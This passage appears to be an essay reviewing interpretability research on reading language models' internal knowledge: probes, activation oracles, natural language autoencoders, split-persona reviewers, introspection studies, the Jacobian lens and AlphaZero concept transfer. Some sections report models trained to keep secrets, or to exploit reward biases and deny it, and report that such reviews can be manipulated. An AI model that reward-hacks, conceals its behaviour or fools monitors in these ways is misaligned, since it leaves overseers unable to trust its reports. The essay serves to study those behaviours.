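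A probe for truth and a probe for belief should also disagree when the model is mistaken. If a model believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a perfect truth probe would mark the statement as false, while a perfect belief probe would mark it as believed. Most experiments train probes on correct answers, which favours probes that track truth rather than belief. Researchers could instead look for a signal that predicts the model's mistakes across many tasks, such as addressing a letter to the Australian government or working out how far its parliament is from Melbourne.

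The signal should also affect what the model does. Mallen and colleagues report that a simple kind of probe, based on the difference between the average activations for true and false statements, found directions that influenced the models' answers far more than those found by two other kinds. But it recovered only slightly more of the gap on Bob's hard questions than one of the other kinds did (69 percent against 68). Influencing a yes-or-no answer is not enough to make the signal a belief, because a belief should have more than one use, unlike the state of Evans's rat.

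Such a test could help even when nobody knows the right answer. Suppose the vault also had a scale under the pedestal, and a signal in the predictor seemed to mean that the diamond was gone. Researchers could change the signal and see whether the predicted weight changed while the predicted video still showed a diamond. If so, the signal would represent more than what people would believe from watching the video.

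## Experiments on translating internal states into words

A model can solve a problem using one method and describe a different one. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how one of the company's language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, adds 36 and 59. The model uses two pathways at once. One combines a number near 36 with a number near 60 to estimate a total near 92. The other detects a number ending in 6 and one ending in 9, then looks up the pair in what amounts to a memorised table to find that the total ends in 5. The model answers 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

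When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. The pathways they had traced contain no such step. The researchers think the model learned to add and learned to explain addition separately. Training shaped the pathways to get sums right, while the explanation imitates the ones people write.

The model also uses the component for 6 and 9 in tasks that don't look like sums, such as predicting the year in a citation from the journal's volume number. When the researchers replaced this component with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. The same component therefore affects behaviour in several tasks, much as Davies requires for tacit knowledge, but the model did not mention it when asked.

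Goodfire's *a geometric calculator* describes another way a model adds without carrying. To add 6 and 8, the model computes in parallel the remainders of the sum when divided by 2, 5, 10 and other numbers. The remainders for 2, 5 and 10 are 0, 4 and 4, which fit 14. The model represents each remainder as a position on a circle, as did the networks that learned modular addition.

The question to Claude may not have been a fair test, because "how did you get that?" invites a description of the method taught in school. By Shanks and St. John's criteria, a failed report is evidence of implicit knowledge only if the question asks for the information the model used. A better test would describe both methods and ask the model which one it used.

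### Training a model to read activations

In LatentQA, which Pan and colleagues introduced in 2024, a language model receives activations from a target model together with a question about them in ordinary language. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained more general readers of this kind. An oracle is a further trained copy of the target model, and it receives each activation through a placeholder in its prompt:

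h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v/‖v‖

Here h is the oracle's own activation at the placeholder and v is the activation from the target. The formula scales v to the length of h before adding it, so activations from different layers have comparable influence.

The researchers trained the oracles on about a million examples. In some, the oracle answered questions about the target's instructions, such as what personality to adopt. In others, it answered yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a review was positive. In the rest, it predicted up to 20 tokens before or after the passage that the activations came from. None of the activations came from a model that had learned to keep a secret.

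Karvonen and colleagues then tested the oracles on such models. Twenty of them had learned to help a user guess a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier method that reads a model's internals. In another test, a model followed an encoded instruction in its prompt without revealing it. The oracle identified the instruction 59 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for the best earlier method. On one of the three secret-keeping tasks, a method that only prompts the model did better than the oracle.

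The secret words are a better test than the encoded instruction of whether the oracle reports the other model's knowledge or its own. Only the fine-tuned models had learned the words, so the oracle could not have supplied them from its own training. The encoded instruction was in the prompt, so an oracle that reconstructed the prompt from the activations might have decoded the instruction itself.

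Karvonen and colleagues also fine-tuned models on facts about 100 invented people, then gave the oracles activations from a prompt that contained only a person's name. The oracles for the open models correctly answered about 14 percent of questions such as what food the person liked, up from about 5 percent before oracle training. For Claude Haiku 3.5, the figure was 35 percent. When asked directly, the open models could answer over 80 percent of such questions, but they did little better than chance when the questions were in yes-or-no form. Their knowledge may have been tied to one kind of question, as it was in the models that memorised biographies. The activations for a name also might not contain the person's favourite food until a question asks about it.

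The oracles often give wrong answers, and they were not trained to express uncertainty. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) adds that their answers can be vague or made up, and tries to improve the oracles with better training conversations and activations from several layers.

A correct answer can also come from the oracle's own knowledge. If the activations only identify the Eiffel Tower, an oracle can answer "France" without any information about the target's knowledge of where the tower is. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that a reader model could do well on a common test without access to the target's internals, and that its descriptions often reflected its own knowledge more than the target's. A good test therefore needs facts on which the two models differ. If someone had edited the target to place the tower in Rome, the answer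 "Italy" would be much more informative.

*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) uses one model to reconstruct the original text from an activation and a separate model to answer questions about the reconstruction, so people can inspect the text that an answer depends on. The method scored up to 17.1 points higher than the strongest earlier method at recovering the gist of a text, and up to 9.3 points higher at recovering its details. But it aims to recover what the target model has read, and that text would not contain a secret word that exists only in the target's weights.

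### Descriptions that identify without explaining

Training an oracle requires questions with known answers. A natural language autoencoder avoids this requirement by using two networks. The first turns an activation into a description in English, and the second tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. A closer reconstruction is supposed to indicate a better description.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) object that a description can contain enough information to identify an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) notes that the training objective does not require descriptions to be faithful, and judges each claim in a description separately.

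*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites evidence of this problem from an experiment by Chalnev. The descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7 percent of the time, but linear probes were better at classifying the same activations. Picking one item from 1,000 requires only about 10 bits, which a few words can supply even if they are false. Training can reward an answer for something other than its truth, as with ARC's reporter.

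### A second persona in the same model

A reader inside the model might have to guess less. *Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026) adds a small set of weights that gives a model a second, "honest" persona. These weights are off while the model answers a user, so they can't affect the answer. The researchers then switch them on and insert an instruction to review the answer, and the persona writes a review that ends in "pass" or "fail".

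To train the persona, the researchers needed cases in which a model had misbehaved and knew it. They gave the model each task twice, once with neutral instructions and once with instructions that encouraged a fault, such as telling it not to upset the user whose essay it was assessing. They then told another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which instructions had produced each answer, and it compared the answers and wrote the reviews for training. This produced 28,321 examples on 11 topics from six models.

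The main test used a version of the language model Llama 3.3 that other researchers had trained to exploit invented biases in its reward system and to deny doing so. One of these biases favours answers that give countries' populations in brackets. Someone unaware of the bias might find such an answer odd but would have no reason to call it misbehaviour.

| Reviewer | Biased answers detected | Clean answers passed | Average |
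|---|---|---|---|
| The biased model without the persona | 0.0% | 100.0% | 50.0% |
| An ordinary Llama 3.3 | 46.1% | 98.3% | 72.2% |
| Persona that processes the conversation again | 96.6% | 95.3% | 96.0% |
| Persona that receives the original activations | 78.0% | 91.5% | 84.8% |

Dietz and colleagues emphasise the improvement from 0 percent, but the biased model scored that low because it had learned to deny everything. The ordinary Llama, which averaged 72.2 percent, is a fairer comparison, though unlike the persona it had no knowledge of the biases and no training in writing reviews. Giving it the same training and asking it to review the same answers would show how much each difference matters.

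The written reviews are better evidence than the scores for the claim that the persona reports the model's own knowledge. In the reviews, the persona often named the particular bias, although none of its training examples contained these biases. When the researchers activated the persona in an empty conversation and asked it about itself, it often listed biases the model had learned. It had no suspicious answer to interpret, so the information must have come from the weights.

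It is less clear whether the persona reads the model's internal state from when it wrote an answer. In the more accurate version, the added weights also process the conversation again, which slightly changes the activations. The version that receives the original activations did worse. The persona in the more accurate version may therefore be recognising a familiar bias in the finished text. The comparison doesn't settle this, because the version with the original activations also has less opportunity to learn which activations to look for.

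The persona generalised to new topics better than probes did. With Qwen3-14B, it was right 90.6 percent of the time on topics left out of its training, compared with 81.0 percent for the probes. However, it was very bad at detecting invented statistics unless its training had included them. Dietz and colleagues suggest that the model may not represent an invented figure as false, in which case the persona would have nothing to report. The persona also sometimes described a bias correctly but still passed the answer. An automated attacker that targeted the review directly could usually manipulate it within a few attempts.

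### Naming a behaviour learned from examples

Models can sometimes describe what they have learned without training in self-description. In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to behave in certain ways and then asked them about the behaviour. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how models trained to take risks called their attitude to lotteries "risk-seeking". According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), a model trained on insecure code could also state that the code it wrote was insecure.

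*Emergent Introspective Awareness* describes an experiment in which Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned two versions of GPT-4o to make decisions using randomly chosen weights for different attributes, such as price and size. Here a weight is how much an attribute counts in a decision, not the strength of a connection in the network. The models could report the weights accurately without seeing their own choices. Because the weights were random, general knowledge would not have helped the models guess them.

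*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) points out that an outsider could estimate such weights by observing enough choices, which is how the researchers measured them. So the model has an advantage only over an observer who sees a single conversation. This matters more for the claim that models have special access to themselves than for the claim that they can re-encode what they know. The models learned the weights from examples of choices and expressed them as numbers, which is a change of format even if an outsider could have estimated the same numbers.

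Wang and colleagues found that a model can learn to be risk-seeking, and to describe itself that way, even when training can change only one vector added to its activations. *Emergent Introspective Awareness* takes this as evidence that the model's self-reports come partly from introspection. But the vector may strengthen a concept of risk that the model already had, and that concept could influence both its choices and its words. The self-reports would then be true and have the right cause, although no process had examined the behaviour. This mechanism would work only for behaviours that match an existing concept, much as GPT-3.5 could identify a code-named city as Paris because it already knew about Paris.

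### Whether a model knows itself better than others do

Researchers can test whether a model has special access to itself by training two models on the same facts about one of them. If the model that the facts describe does better, its advantage must come from something besides the training data. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) found such an advantage when models predicted how they would behave in hypothetical situations. The models also adjusted their predictions when the researchers changed the models' behaviour.

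Later results are less favourable. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) used the same control with Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1, training each to predict how changes in a prompt would affect its own answers or the other model's. Each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) mentions another study, which tested whether models could identify temperature, a setting that controls how random their output is. They were no better at identifying their own temperature than that of other models.

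Models also behave so much alike that a generic guess can look like self-knowledge. Suppose models typically agree with 80 percent of some set of statements, and one model agrees with 85 percent. If it estimates its own rate at 80 percent, it will be only 5 points off, even though it has missed the entire difference between itself and a typical model. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) therefore asks models how they differ from a typical model, and concludes that deployed models lack this knowledge.

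Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, tested whether models have special access to their own internal features, which are directions in a model's activations. If a direction is active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", for example, a good description would be "city names". They trained several models to describe features of Llama-3.1-8B, using descriptions from an automated method as the right answers.

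| Source of the description | Score on new features | Score on whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B itself | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, a close relative | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, after matching its activations to the target's | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Copied from the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 38.9 |

The first score measures how similar a description is to the reference description, and the second measures how well it predicts where the activation is strong. Li and colleagues conclude that models have privileged access to their own internals, because the target model did better than larger or unrelated models.

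But Llama-3-8B, a different model, did just as well. The largest model also improved greatly once the researchers taught it to convert the target's activations into something closer to its own format. *Can LLMs Introspect?* attributes such advantages to architecture, since a model already works in its own format, which another model has to learn to translate. That seems the better explanation. In Kirsh's terms, the information is more explicit for the target and closely related models than for unrelated ones.

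### The representations a model can talk about

Instead of training a translator, Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the parts of a model's activations that affect what it might say. Their method, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in an activation at layer ℓ would change the activations in the final layer, at the same and later positions in the text. They average this effect over 1,000 texts:

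J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final/∂h_ℓ

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W × norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

Here h_ℓ is an activation, norm adjusts its scale, and W and softmax turn the result into a score for every token in the model's vocabulary, as the model's own final step does. The average over many texts is meant to pick out what the model could talk about in general, not just what it is about to write in one text. The lens also gives a direction for each token, along which researchers can change the activations.

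For example, they told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. The lens showed "Soccer" just before the model answered. When they replaced the "Soccer" direction with the "Rugby" direction, the model answered "Rugby". This result is only moderately surprising, because the lens selects directions by their effect on words.

More informative experiments changed a concept that appeared in neither the prompt nor the model's output. Completing a sentence about how many legs a web-spinning animal has requires the concept "spider". Exchanging that concept for "ant" changed the model's answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, these exchanges produced the answer that fit the new concept 70 percent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54 percent in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Exchanging the concepts took effect earlier in the network than exchanging the answers directly, so "ant" probably did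 not change the answer just because its representation also contained "6".

Several processes can use the same representation. Exchanging the model's representation of "France" for that of "China" made it give China's capital, language or continent, depending on the question. This is good evidence that the knowledge is explicit, but only 76 of 192 such tests with countries, months, animals and numbers gave the matching answer. Doubling the strength of the change raised this to 101.

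They also split the representation of each concept into the part that the lens directions capture and the rest. When a model had to name something it was thinking of, changing the part captured by the lens put the new word among its top five answers in 59 percent of tests, while changing the rest did so in 5 percent. Yet the captured part accounted for only 6 or 7 percent of the variation in the representation. A description based on the lens therefore omits most of what is in the activations, even when it captures the part that matters for what the model reports.

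Much of the model's internal state outside this part supports routine processing. When asked to name an author who wrote in the language of a Spanish passage, the model named García Márquez. After "Spanish" was replaced with "French" in its internal state, it named Victor Hugo but still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The lens showed "Spanish" in both tasks, but the word affected only the answer about the author.

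Line breaks gave an even clearer case. When the model continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke the lines in about the right place, but no number appeared in the lens. When asked how many characters a line had, it answered 46, and numbers did appear. Exchanging the forties for the sixties changed the answer to 65 but did not affect where the model broke lines. The model could therefore use its knowledge of line length to break lines without having that knowledge in a form it could report, and a question could bring the number into that form. This resembles redescription, although the model might have counted again to answer the question instead of re-encoding the count it used for line breaks.

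Gurnee and colleagues then removed the ten most active lens directions at each position, except those for words the model was about to write. The models could still classify texts and answer multiple-choice questions, but at the highest setting they failed almost all questions that required an unspoken intermediate step. They did better on mathematical problems when they wrote out the steps than when they had to answer immediately, apparently because having intermediate results in the text made up for some of the loss.

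Removing these directions also made the models' accounts of their own experience more detached. But it had the same effect when they described another person's experience, so the result doesn't show that the original accounts came from observing themselves.

In another experiment, the researchers trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour also improved when nobody interrupted, and removing the representations related to those principles undid most of the improvement. This fits Dennett's suspicion that words make knowledge available for other uses, but it does not show that language is necessary, since these models learned from text from the start.

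The lens translates only part of the model's internal states into words. In its basic form, it finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its output is mostly noise in the first third of the network. It also shows results more readily than methods. As Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42 and finally 49. This reveals the order of the steps, but not whether the model adds 4 and 17 by carrying, by combining an estimate with a last digit or in some other way.

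### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

All these methods depend on words that people already have. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried to convey knowledge that might have no human name. They studied AlphaZero, a program that became better than any human at chess by playing against itself. They defined a concept as a unit of knowledge that someone can pass on and that helps with a task, and represented each one as a vector v in AlphaZero's activations:

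minimise ‖v‖₁, subject to the constraints that define the concept

The quantity ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the vector's entries. Making it small tends to set many entries to zero, which leaves out irrelevant information. To find concepts behind whole plans, the researchers used both AlphaZero's network and its search through possible moves.

The researchers kept a concept only if it contained information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human games, and if another AI system could learn and use it. They then chose chess positions that illustrated each concept. In one position, most players would continue their attack by capturing with a rook, but AlphaZero moves its queen back to start regrouping on the other side of the board.

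Four top grandmasters tried such positions before and after seeing AlphaZero's moves. All four got better at finding the moves AlphaZero would choose, and their comments suggested that they understood its plans. Four players are too few to show how well the method would work for others. Some of the improvement may also have come from practice at predicting AlphaZero rather than from learning the particular concepts.

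Schut and colleagues deliberately avoided putting the concepts into words and relied on the grandmasters to generalise from examples. The players therefore did the last step of the translation themselves, using what they already knew about chess. A player could learn to choose the right move and still explain it by a principle that AlphaZero does not use. One way to check the explanation would be to have the player give it to another grandmaster in words alone, and test whether the second grandmaster also gets better at finding AlphaZero's moves.
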